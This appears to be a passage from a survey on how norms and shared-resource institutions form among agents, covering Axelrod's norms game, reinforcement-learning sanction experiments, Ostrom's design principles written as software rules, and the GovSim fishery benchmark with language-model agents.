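The last two rows apply only to a second version of the game. In the first version, a little vengefulness is enough to deter defection. Suppose S is 0.5 and the 19 other players each have a vengefulness of 1/7, the lowest value above zero. On average, 9.5 of them see a defection and about 1.4 punish it, so the defector gains 3 points and loses about 12.

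Punishment has the same weakness here as in the public goods game, because only the punisher gives up points to carry it out. Even if each punishment were certain to prevent one later defection, the punisher would give up 2 points to save 1, while 18 bystanders would each save a point without giving up any.

After every four rounds, the program replaced the population. It copied the highest scorers twice, dropped the lowest scorers, copied the rest once and occasionally altered a trait at random. Vengeful agents tended to score badly and so left fewer copies. As vengefulness declined, bold agents escaped punishment and multiplied. Selection thus produced second-order free riding without any agent having to reason about it. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations had three quite different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse.

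He then added a metanorm, a norm of punishing agents that see a defection and don't punish it. Each of the 18 remaining agents notices the lapse with probability S and punishes it with probability equal to its own vengefulness. If both are 0.5, an agent that ignores a defection receives 4.5 punishments and loses 40.5 points on average, whereas an agent that punishes the defector loses 2. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm.

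### Running the game for longer

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's game and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

The norm's success helps explain this. When nobody defects, nobody has to punish, so a forgiving agent scores as well as a vengeful one and vengefulness drifts at random. If it happens to be low when defections resume, too few agents punish them and the norm breaks down. The norm is also weak when defections are hard to see. When S is 0.01, agents who ignore a defection are rarely punished, even if every agent is fully vengeful. Ignoring a defection therefore loses an agent 1.6 points on average, less than the 2 points it would lose by punishing.

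The result also depended on Axelrod's extreme penalties. An agent could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting, but it could lose up to 171 for its defection and up to 3,078 for not punishing others' defections. Under the metanorm, agents lost points for failing to punish, and those who punished them for it lost points too. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both losses to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. They consider the smaller values more realistic, because people may grumble at someone who arrives late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who fail to grumble. The norm also collapsed faster when the traits changed at random less often, and under some equally plausible ways of choosing which agents to copy.

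Raising the reward for defection from 3 points to 10 made the norm last in almost all runs. Agents then defected often and visibly enough for others to catch those that let a defection go unpunished. This result depends on Axelrod's assumption that a single trait governs both punishing defectors and punishing agents that fail to punish them. If the two could vary separately, agents that obeyed the norm but left all enforcement to others would probably take over.

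### How a reinforcement-learning agent changes

Unlike Axelrod's agents, which never changed during their lives, a reinforcement-learning agent changes by trial and error. In the experiments described below, the agent is a neural network that takes in an image of its surroundings and outputs an action, such as turning left, and a prediction of future reward. The training program compares this prediction with the reward that follows. It then adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the action more likely in similar situations if it turned out better than predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. The method works poorly when consequences arrive late. If an agent eats twenty berries and later does badly, it has little information about which berry was responsible. This difficulty is called the credit assignment problem.

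### A useless taboo that helps

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) built a simulation to study this problem. The agents began with no concept of a norm or a punishment, and no knowledge of the game. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, moved around a two-dimensional landscape, and each earned 4 points for every berry it ate. Berries were plentiful, so the agents did not compete for them. Pink berries were poisonous. A hundred time steps after eating one, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry, with no visible sign that it had been poisoned.

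Agents could also fire a "punishing beam" at a neighbour, which cost the user 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

| Condition | Taboo berries | Effect of punishing an agent that ate one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | none | no such agents; using the beam always costs 20 |
| Important rule | the poisonous berry | the punisher gains 15 instead of losing 20 |
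| Silly rule | the poisonous berry and a harmless one | the punisher gains 15 instead of losing 20 |

An agent that ate a taboo berry immediately appeared to the other agents in a different colour, but could not see the change itself. A punishment soon afterwards took away the reward from nearly nine berries. This gave the agent a much clearer signal than the poison's delayed effects.

Groups with the important rule earned more than groups without rules, even after losses from punishment. Groups that also had the silly rule did even better. Their agents learned sooner to punish offenders and to avoid taboo berries. The benefit appeared in the middle stages of learning.

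This is surprising, because the second taboo protected nobody and every punishment left the group 20 points poorer (the punisher gained 15 and the offender lost 35). Köster and colleagues explain it by the difference between learning to enforce and learning to comply. To enforce a taboo, an agent must notice a marked neighbour, approach it and aim the beam, whichever berry the offender ate. To comply, it must learn which berries to avoid. A second taboo produces more offenders, which gives agents more practice at enforcement. Once agents punish offenders reliably, the others can learn more easily what to avoid, including the poison. The researchers examined what individual agents had learned and found that compliance built on other agents' earlier learning of enforcement.

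The experiment is good evidence about how these skills develop, but the researchers settled the two hardest questions in advance by choosing the taboos and rewarding agents for enforcing them. Axelrod's punishers lost 2 points each time they punished, whereas these agents gained 15, so they had no reason to leave punishment to others. The silly rule also did little harm, because an agent that gave up one harmless kind of berry could easily find another. If food were scarce, that harm might outweigh the benefit of the extra practice.

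### Learning the norm from the sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let a norm emerge in simulations without defining any action as right or wrong in advance. An agent could stun any neighbour within range with a beam. For every opportunity to do so, a record visible to all agents showed what the scene looked like and whether the agent had fired. The researchers compare this record to a database in which cars log every time one driver honks at another.

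Each agent had two neural networks. One chose its actions. The other was a classifier, which learned from the shared record to predict whether the group would punish what the agent was looking at. The agent then received an extra reward for punishing in line with that prediction:

- +α if it fired and the classifier put the chance of punishment at 50% or more;
- −β if it fired and the classifier put the chance below 50%;
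- nothing if it did not fire.

The classifier thus served as a normative expectation in Bicchieri's sense, a belief about what others disapprove of. The extra reward replaced Axelrod's metanorm. Agents enforced the norm because doing so was rewarding in itself, so the others did not have to watch for agents that failed to punish. Agents got no direct reward for complying, but they learned to comply because a first hit froze them for 25 time steps, and a second soon afterwards took away 10 points and removed them from the game for another 25.

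In the first of two environments, 16 agents ate red, green and blue berries. Half of them earned 2 points for red, the other half earned 2 for green, and every agent earned 1 for any other colour. Berries ripened faster when there were more of the same colour, so the group did best by planting a single colour, but each agent preferred eating to planting. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and could turn grey when it ate, which made free riders visible. In the second environment, apples grew only if agents concentrated on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, and each agent again preferred eating to working.

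The researchers compared these groups with groups of ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, in 20 runs of the berry environment and ten of the pollution environment. With the classifier and its reward, the leading colour came to make up more than half of the berries on average, and the groups in the pollution environment concentrated on one kind. Total rewards were higher in both environments, even after subtracting the penalties for being hit. The agents with the classifier fired the beam about as often as the ordinary agents in the berry environment and more often in the pollution environment, so the improvement must have come from how they used it.

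Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than ordinary agents but worse than agents with the full shared record.

However, when the classifier kept learning throughout, total rewards in the pollution environment rose sharply and then fell. To avoid this, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier after at most 100 million time steps. They are not sure why rewards fell. One possibility is that once agents stop free riding, the record no longer contains examples of free riders being punished, and the classifier stops identifying free riding as something the group disapproves of. Vengefulness faded in Axelrod's model for a similar reason. Freezing the classifier prevents the fall in rewards, but the agent then can't recognise later changes in the group's norm.

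### Bad norms, well enforced

Vinitsky and colleagues' other explanation is more troubling. Early in training, agents fire partly at random and sometimes hit agents that are cooperating. If this continues after most of the group has begun to cooperate, the classifier may learn that the group punishes cooperation and start to recommend punishing it. Nothing in the design would correct this mistake, because the classifier learns only what the group punishes, not whether the punishment does any good.

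The berry environment contains a milder example. Each patch ripens at a rate proportional to the number of patches of the same colour, so a field of one colour yields about three times as many berries as a field split equally among three colours. If the evenly split field yields one berry per agent in a given period, and agents eat whatever ripens, their average reward is 1.33 points. In the same period, the average is 3 points in an all-blue field and 4.5 in an all-red or all-green one, ignoring the time spent planting and punishing.

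Some groups nevertheless settled on blue. If agents happen to plant blue and punish free riders early on, their classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved, and the group stays with blue. Half the agents would earn twice as much per berry if the group had settled on red, and the other half would lose nothing. But the blue norm is much better than no agreement, and an agent that starts planting red turns red, which exposes it to punishment. In the naming game, the committed agents that overturned a convention only lost points for mismatches, whereas agents trying to move a group from blue to red might also spend much of their time frozen.

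Accurate classifiers and high compliance are therefore no evidence that a norm is worth having. Researchers have to judge that by comparing the group's reward under the norm with the reward it could get under others. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They regard this as an advantage for social science, since human societies have many such norms. But it also gives anyone deploying the agents a reason to decide separately which norms the agents may enforce.

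The silly-rule experiment suggests the same thing. If practice with a pointless taboo makes agents better at enforcing a useful one, it should also make them better at enforcing a harmful one, such as a taboo on reporting faults.

People could try to correct a bad norm by adding their own sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that people and machines might use the same channel, for instance by leaving one-star reviews. But their classifier learns from what was punished, regardless of who punished it. If a few people and thousands of agents add to the same record of sanctions, the people's disapproval will have little effect unless the designer gives it extra weight.

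### From trained networks to language models

Both experiments predate today's language-model agents and trained networks from scratch. *Normative Modules* (2024) addresses the problem for agents built on language models. It argues that these agents need "normative competence", the ability to recognise the norms and institutions that a population acts on, and the ability and incentive to comply with them and punish breaches. It proposes adding a component to the agents' architecture for reasoning about classification institutions, which label conduct as acceptable or unacceptable.

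A classification institution need not enforce norms itself. Köster and colleagues give the example of medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could publicly label acts as unlawful, but there were no public enforcers. Citizens had to shun outlaws and could seize their property.

The component in *Normative Modules* learns, among other things, which classification is authoritative. For example, an agent in a company might find both an official access policy and an outdated internal web page, and need to work out which one its colleagues will hold it to. Learning which source is authoritative could be much quicker than inferring a norm from thousands of separate punishments, and an agent that knows the authority can adapt as soon as the authority changes a rule. This does not solve the problem of bad norms, because an authority can also forbid harmless or useful conduct.

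The larger difficulty in applying the earlier results is that most deployed language-model agents adapt differently. In the berry environment of Vinitsky and colleagues, agents did most of their learning in the first 100 million time steps, as the training program adjusted each network's weights. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, but the weights of most deployed agents stay fixed while they work. These agents adapt only through their context, the text the model receives at each step, which can include notes or records the software saved earlier.

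A language model that reads "pink berries reduce later rewards" has no credit assignment problem to solve. It has also read a great deal about rules and punishment, whereas the agents in the berry world had to learn how to aim at an offender. The silly rule helped those agents by giving them practice at skills that a language model may already have, so there is no good reason to expect silly rules to help a language model.

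Penalties are less certain to work on language models. A penalty changed the weights of the earlier agents whether or not they understood it, but a language model with fixed weights may read that it has lost points and carry on as before. Enforcement is also less certain. Vinitsky and colleagues built in a reward for punishing, whereas a language model may not be inclined to punish at its own expense, although some have done so in public goods games.

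A norm that an agent learns from text also lasts only as long as the text does. If the software deletes the record of a sanction, or shortens it to make room for newer material, the agent may lose the norm at once. A new copy of the agent starts without the norm unless it receives the same record. A population that keeps its norms in text therefore needs somebody to write and update the text and decide who may change it.

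## Ostrom's principles for shared resources, written as software

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal gets its full value, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. So they all keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Scholars who accepted this reasoning often recommended that governments or private owners take control of shared resources.

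In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom described farmers, herders and fishers in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and elsewhere who managed shared resources without state control or privatization. They made and enforced their own rules, some of them for centuries. She drew her eight design principles from comparing these groups with others that had failed.

Pitt and Mertzani (2024) point out in *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* that Ostrom's finding limits Hardin's argument but doesn't refute it. Herders who cannot talk, watch one another or agree on limits may well ruin their pasture. The agents that drained the energy reserve were in much the same position. She objected to policies that treat these constraints as fixed, because many communities had changed them.

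### Eight principles in one irrigation system

One of Ostrom's cases is the irrigated land around Valencia, Spain. In 1435, 84 farmers who drew water from two connected canals met at a monastery to approve rules for sharing it. The table describes their system under each of the eight principles and adds a counterpart for software agents that share a pool of credit, like the office agents in the Australian report.

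| Principle | Around Valencia | Among software agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | The right to water belongs to particular plots of land | A register lists the agents that may spend from the pool |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions | Farmers take water in turn, but in a severe drought the neediest crops come first | The software switches to rationing when credit runs low |
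| 3. Collective choice: most people affected by the rules can help change them | Farmers elect their canal's officials and approve its rules | Agents, or the people they work for, vote on how to divide the credit |
| 4. Monitoring by people who use the resource or answer to its users | Guards patrol the canals, and farmers waiting for water watch those ahead of them | A monitor compares each agent's spending with its allowance |
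| 5. Graduated sanctions | Fines are usually small and depend on the offence | A first breach brings a short suspension, and later ones bring longer suspensions |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A water court meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral and rules on the spot | An agent can appeal against a suspension |
| 7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | Rulers have largely left the farmers to run their canals | The operator does not override the group's rules at will |
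| 8. Nested layers, in larger systems | Each canal manages itself, and the court brings several canals together | Each team manages its own share under a company-wide limit |

The principles support one another. Valencia's farmers irrigate in turn, so the next in line is usually nearby and has good reason to notice if a neighbour takes too long. The allocation rule thus provides most of the monitoring with almost no extra effort.

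Rice farming in Bali shows how nested layers can balance competing needs. Planting at different times spreads neighbouring farmers' demand for water, but planting simultaneously starves pests between harvests. Pitt and Mertzani describe how networks of water temples coordinate planting at the scale where yields are highest, which is larger than one farmers' association and smaller than the whole river catchment.

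Principle 7 is the hardest to transfer to AI agents. Ostrom's farmers were citizens with a claim to run their own affairs, whereas the people responsible for a group of agents need to be able to overrule it. An operator can still follow a known procedure when overruling the group, which would preserve some of the predictability that the principle gives human groups.

### How the principles fared in human groups

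Ostrom derived the principles from cases she already knew, so they needed testing on others. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies published after her book. They extracted 77 cases from the more detailed ones and recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully and which principles were present. They split three of the principles in two. Many case descriptions did not cover every principle, so the number of cases differs by principle.

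| Condition | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1A. Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1B. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2A. Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Collective choice | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4A. Active monitors | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
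| 4B. Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Recognised right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every condition was more common among the successes. Nested layers had the weakest association with success, and the only one that missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The right to organise and clear boundaries around the resource were the next weakest. The strongest association was for monitors who are users or answer to them, although it relies on only nine failures. Having monitors at all was less strongly associated with success. This difference matters for software because the operator usually owns the monitoring tools, and the agents' other principals may have no say in how those tools work.

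These are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India where forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. The reviewers also had to test each principle separately because of the missing information, so the review does not show whether a community needs all eight or which combinations work. They recommend treating the principles as factors that make success more likely.

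The principles also leave out conditions that may have made them work. Critics cited in the review argue that Ostrom's communities lasted because their members were vulnerable to one another or trusted one another. Communities also seem to manage a resource less well when they depend on it less, for example after gaining access to outside markets. Agents that can switch to another pool of credit may likewise manage a shared pool less well, because they depend on it less.

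### Rules that software can apply

Multi-agent researchers designed rules for software long before they took up Ostrom's work. In *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995), Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied laws that a designer chooses before the agents start, such as traffic rules for robots. A useful law prevents collisions but still lets every robot reach its destination. They assumed that the robots would obey the law, and showed that finding a useful one is computationally hard in general.

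That assumption is unsafe when different people build the agents. Electronic institutions address this by controlling what agents can do inside a shared system. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) uses a Spanish fish market as its main example. The institution consists of connected "scenes", such as registration, the auction and payment. Each scene has roles, such as buyer or auctioneer, and a protocol that determines which messages each role may send and when. The designer can require bids to come from registered buyers during an auction without knowing how those buyers decide what to bid.

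In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) added rules that members could change while the system was running. They expressed Ostrom's first six principles in the Event Calculus, a logical language for describing how events change what is true. They satisfied the seventh by excluding outside authorities from the model, and left the eighth for later.

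Their rules rely on a distinction between being able to do something and having the power to make it count. Anyone can shout "sold" at an auction, but only the auctioneer's shout transfers the fish. Pitt and colleagues gave such powers to roles. A head runs votes, allocates the resource and imposes sanctions, a gatekeeper admits and excludes members, and a monitor reports breaches. One of the rules amounts to this:

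*An agent has the power to demand resources at time T if, at T, it is a member, it has not yet made a demand in this round, and its sanction level is 0.*

Suppose the members have voted for a ration of 50 units. An agent demands 60, the head allocates 50, and the agent takes 60 anyway. If the monitor reports this, the agent's count of offences rises from 0 to 1, and the head gains the power to raise the agent's sanction level to 1. If the head does so, the agent's demands no longer count under the rule above. The head can later reset the sanction level to 0, but the offence stays on the agent's record unless the agent wins an appeal. The "or else" in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar becomes a sequence of steps, and an agent is responsible for each one.

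### Turning the principles on

Pitt and colleagues tested the rules by simulating 120 agents, 100 of them members of the institution, that drew on a pool of up to 10,000 units. Each member asked for 50 units on average in nine steps out of ten, so total demand was about 4,500 units a step. The pool refilled after each step at a rate that changed every 50 steps. At the low rate, it gained at most 3,500 units a step. A run ended when the pool was empty, when no members were left, or after 500 steps.

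In every experiment, half the outsiders took resources without permission. The researchers could also have half the members cheat, taking up to 20% more than their allocation, and could add accidents, in which 5% of members took more or less than they intended. They then activated the principles cumulatively and ran each condition 100 times. Total use, the amount the agents obtained over a whole run, had a theoretical maximum of about 2,002 thousand units.

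| Who broke the rules | Active principles | Outcome | Total use (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders | 1 | every pool ran dry after about 140 steps | 597 |
| Outsiders | 1–2 | a fifth of the pools lasted more than twice as long | 780 |
| Outsiders | 1–3 | every pool lasted 500 steps | 1,993 |
| Outsiders and members, with accidents | 1–3 | four fifths ran dry before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 765 |
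| Outsiders and members, with accidents | 1–4 | very few ran dry, but far more than 50 members were gone | 1,000 |
| Outsiders and members, with accidents | 1–5 | none ran dry, and many more members stayed | 1,537 |
| Outsiders and members, with accidents | 1–6 | very few ran dry, and even more members stayed | 1,581 |

The largest improvement came with the third principle, when members began to vote at every step on how to share the pool. They chose a queue when the pool was well stocked and rationing otherwise. Without the vote, an outside party made the choice by the same method, but only once every 50 steps. When the refill rate was low, demand exceeded it by at least 1,000 units a step, so even a full pool would run out in about ten steps if members took everything they asked for. The experiment therefore shows the value of changing rules quickly, but an outside party that reviewed the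 rule at every step might have done just as well as the members.

The case for graduated sanctions is clearer. With monitoring but no graduated sanctions or appeals, the gatekeeper excluded a member after its first reported offence, even if it was accidental. The monitor checked a tenth of the members at each step. If accidents strike members at random and half of those accidents involve taking too much, an honest member had a 0.25% chance per step of being caught taking too much by accident, and about a 71% chance of being caught at least once over 500 steps. Under graduated sanctions, a member lost access for five steps after a first offence, ten after a second and 15 after a third, and faced exclusion only after that.

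Monitoring could also do harm. Each check used 50 units from the pool, so checking ten members a step used 500, more than the 450 or so extra units that half the members would take by cheating by the full 20%. In a population of honest members, this level of monitoring emptied every pool before step 150, although the same groups lasted all 500 steps with no monitoring of members. When half the members cheated deliberately and there were no accidents, checking ten members a step reduced the share of pools that ran dry from 100% to 30%. With only one check a step, almost 95% still ran dry before step 175.

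A designer thus has to know roughly how honest the agents are before deciding how closely to monitor them. The problem may be smaller for software that logs every transaction anyway, but it remains when a check requires judgement, such as when a second language model has to read the first one's messages.

Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind, but their results are more mixed. Three principles were enough when members were honest, adding heavy monitoring to those three was disastrous, and adding an appeals process to the first five principles caused a few pools to run dry that would otherwise have survived. The researchers also added the principles in a fixed order, so they did not test most combinations.

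### What scripted agents can show

The researchers decided how many agents cheated, by how much, and how they responded to being caught. A member returning from a suspension could become more compliant, and when the gatekeeper eliminated an outsider for stealing, the other outsiders took it as a warning. Much of the success of graduated sanctions depends on these scripted responses, because second chances help the group only if enough offenders improve. If an agent cheats at every step and never reforms, a monitor with a one-in-ten chance of checking it catches it after ten active steps on average. Immediate exclusion removes the agent at that point. Under graduated sanctions, it has to be caught four times and serve 30 steps of suspension, so it remains a member for about 70 steps.

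The monitor always reported accurately, someone always filled each role, and no agent tried to bribe the head or rig a vote. The only form of cheating was taking too much after an allocation. Agents that chose their own tactics might also exaggerate their needs before the allocation, appeal against every sanction to waste the head's time, or return under a new identity.

The simulation still shows that six of Ostrom's principles can be written precisely enough for a computer to apply, that the resulting rules can work together, and that at least one kind of population does well under them. It can also expose a bad design with little effort, as it did with excessive monitoring. But it can't show whether unscripted agents will follow the rules or care about the sanctions. Because sanctions may not matter to such agents, Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents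 in the built environment*, favours regimentation in buildings, where an independent checker would block forbidden commands before they reach the equipment, with a right of appeal in case the checker is wrong.

### Competence and values

Ruan (2026) argues in *Governance by Design* that Ostrom's broader framework for analysing institutions concentrates on particular sets of rules and doesn't systematically cover everything a society needs. Ruan starts instead from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's view that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, hold its members together and maintain its values. Dividing each of these functions into four gives sixteen institutions, including one that certifies what agents can do and others that pass on values to them.

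Both are real gaps in the eight principles. Ruan's main example is OpenClaw, a network whose agents can install skills (add-on packages) published by strangers. Attackers circulated 1,184 malicious skills. Under Ostrom's first principle, the operators of such a network decide who may take part, but the principle doesn't cover how to test whether an agent is competent or a skill is safe. Pitt and colleagues' entry rule could include such a test, since it can require applicants to meet any stated condition, but somebody still has to design and run it.

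Ostrom had less reason to cover these matters. Valencia's farmers already knew how to irrigate and had grown up learning from their neighbours what was fair. Agents get their skills and dispositions from developers who may be far away and may replace the underlying model next month. After such an update, a group of agents could behave quite differently even if its rules, roles and voting procedure stayed the same.

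The evidence for Ruan's alternative is much weaker than the evidence for Ostrom's principles. Ruan finds that OpenClaw has at most 19% of the functions on the list, but this doesn't show that the missing ones caused its problems or that adding them would help. Ruan presents the claim that a society needs all sixteen institutions as an empirically untested design recommendation, and accepts that a stable agent society with fewer than half of them would count against it. Ostrom's principles cover less but have been compared with dozens of successes and failures. It makes sense for a designer to use them for the shared resource and to treat Ruan's list as further questions. Pitt and colleagues' simulation could not have revealed either gap, because they had programmed every agent to know how to take part and how to respond to a sanction.

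## A shared fishery run by language models: GovSim

Pitt and colleagues decided in advance how many agents in their simulation would cheat. GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) leaves that decision to language models. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five agents a shared lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish.

Each month, the five agents privately choose how much to catch. The program carries out their choices at once, shows everyone what each agent took, and lets the agents discuss it freely. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most 12 months. All five agents use the same model and receive the same instructions, which explain how the fish regrow and are worded to avoid encouraging either cooperation or greed.

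Two other scenarios use the same numbers. In the pasture scenario, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on 100 hectares of grass, and each sheep eats one hectare a month. In the pollution scenario, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a shared river.

### A good month and a bad one

Suppose the lake is full and each agent catches 10 tons. Together they take 50, and the other 50 double to 100. They can repeat this every month, so each agent ends the year with 120 tons.

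If each agent catches 15 tons instead, they take 75, and the remaining 25 double to only 50. They can then take at most 25 tons, or 5 each, without shrinking the stock further. If they try to catch 15 each again, they empty the lake. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the stock collapses, and each agent ends with a sixth of what it could have had.

One agent can still gain by overfishing. If it takes 30 tons while the others take 10 each, 30 tons remain and double to 60. To refill the lake by the following month, the group must leave 50 tons, so it can catch only 10 instead of the usual 50. If the agents share that reduction equally, each catches 8 tons less. The agent that overfished is still 12 tons ahead, while each of the others is 8 behind and the group has lost 20.

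### The results in 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario. Five models kept the resource going for 12 months in at least one run:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 (40%) | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 (20%) | 4.5 |
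| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 3.9 |

The others in the main comparison did not get that far, and most used up the resource in the first month. The first harvest comes before the first discussion, so those groups failed before their members had communicated with each other.

Talking helped the models that got past the first month. When the researchers removed the discussions from the four best models' runs, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, these limits were norms, with no "or else", because GovSim had no fines or exclusion. Remarks that excused or punished somebody's conduct made up only about 1% of the dialogue.

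The researchers also tested whether such agreements would survive a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to reach an agreement before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and no knowledge of what had happened. Five of 15 groups lasted the year, compared with eight of 15 in the original runs, and average survival fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a large catch in the fourth month but cut back after talking with the others. The difference of three surviving groups could easily be due to chance. The newcomer was also both greedy and uninformed, so the test can't separate the effects of greed and ignorance.

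In the last intervention, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. This is a version of what moral philosophers call universalisation, the test of asking "What if everybody did that?" Average survival rose by four months, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 tons or the equivalent.

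### Calculation, restraint or rules

A group may preserve a lake because its members can work out the sustainable harvest, because they are disposed to take little, or because an institution changed what they did. As with the energy reserve, the right remedy depends on the cause. Each explanation calls for a different comparison:

| Explanation | Comparison that tests it |
| --- | --- |
| The agents can calculate the sustainable harvest | The same agents with and without the correct figure |
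| The agents are disposed to restraint | Different models or personalities, all with the correct figure and no added rules |
| The institution changed their conduct | The same agents with the same information, with and without the institution |

Piatti and colleagues favour the first explanation for most of the failures. They gave each model sets of 150 problems about the game and compared the scores with how long its groups survived. Even the best models chose a sustainable harvest when alone at most 30% of the time. The ability to do this accounted for 92% of the variation in survival between models, but that is a correlation across models that differ in many ways besides arithmetic, including how their developers trained them to treat other people's interests.

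The universalisation sentence is better evidence because the researchers added it to the same models. However, it asked the agents to consider everybody's conduct and also gave them the sustainable threshold, which the program had already calculated. A control that gave only the threshold would show how much the moral idea contributed.

A replication suggests that the number accounted for much of the effect. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the fishery with eight of the original models, three times per condition. The fishery again lasted the full year with GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, and again collapsed within two months with the six smaller or older models. When the universalisation sentence was added, it also lasted the year with GPT-3.5 and both Llama 3 models, but still collapsed in the first month with the two Llama 2 models.

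They then added newer models, including GPT-4o-mini. Without the sentence, GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each and emptied the lake at once. When given the sentence, the agents lasted all 12 months and each ended with exactly 120 tons, the equivalent of 10 tons a month. A small model could run the fishery perfectly once it had the figure, which weakens the original conclusion that only the largest models can cooperate sustainably. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, did almost as well without the sentence.

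GPT-4o seems to have succeeded for a different reason. Its groups survived every run of the replication without help, but each agent caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons. When the agents were given the threshold, the catch rose to 116 tons each. They had apparently been cautious without knowing how much they could safely take. Survival rates alone would not have shown this, because a group that leaves far too many fish in the lake survives just as well as one that calculates correctly.

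Curvo and colleagues found that translating the instructions into Japanese made little difference, but changing the scenario had a larger effect. They turned the fishery into a house where rubbish accumulates and the occupants have to remove it, which they say is mathematically the same game. Of eleven models that played both versions, three survived every run of the fishery and eight survived every run of the house. Agents in the house also discussed taking turns, which they did not do in the fishery.

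Arithmetic ability can't easily explain why the same model failed one game and passed the other. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models treat losses differently from gains, or that they learned from text how people share chores. A simpler explanation may be that the model tends to answer with large numbers, which would empty the lake in one game and keep the house clean in the other.

Groups that mixed models provide some evidence that conversation changes how agents behave. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month, then cut back after the others proposed a limit, and the group lasted the year. One run in three lasted the year with two GPT-4o-mini agents, and none did with three or four. But the other agents both told GPT-4o-mini the limit and expressed disapproval, so this result does not separate the effect of information from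 that of social pressure. The result also depended on the partner model, since groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

### Newer models

The models in the original benchmark are well out of date, and researchers who use the fishery today usually change its rules, so recent scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. He kept the 100-ton lake but made each agent need 7 tons a month. An agent that caught less had to use its savings, and dropped out permanently when they ran out. Agents could therefore fail by catching too little as well as too much, though a steady catch of 7 to 10 tons was safe.

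In the condition without laws, 21 of 40 runs (52.5%) lasted 12 months with nobody starving, and 29 lasted with at least one agent left. These are pooled results from models of very different sizes, several of them small, so they do not show how the best models of 2026 would do. They do show that newer models don't reliably solve the problem just by talking. (In another condition, which a later section describes, the agents could write binding laws.)

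Better reasoning is not always enough either. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and o3, in a related game in which some groups have a boss or king. GPT-4o and o3 scored highly on tests about the game and survived for a long time. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini got nearly everything right on several of these tests but did not survive as long. Teaching a model more arithmetic is unlikely to help if it can already work out a sustainable harvest in a test but still takes more in the game.

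### Voting on a norm

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, made the calculation harder. Their agents chose how much effort to put into fishing without being told how effort translated into later rewards, so they had to infer this from their own catches and from what happened to others. Each agent also used up a fixed amount per round. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

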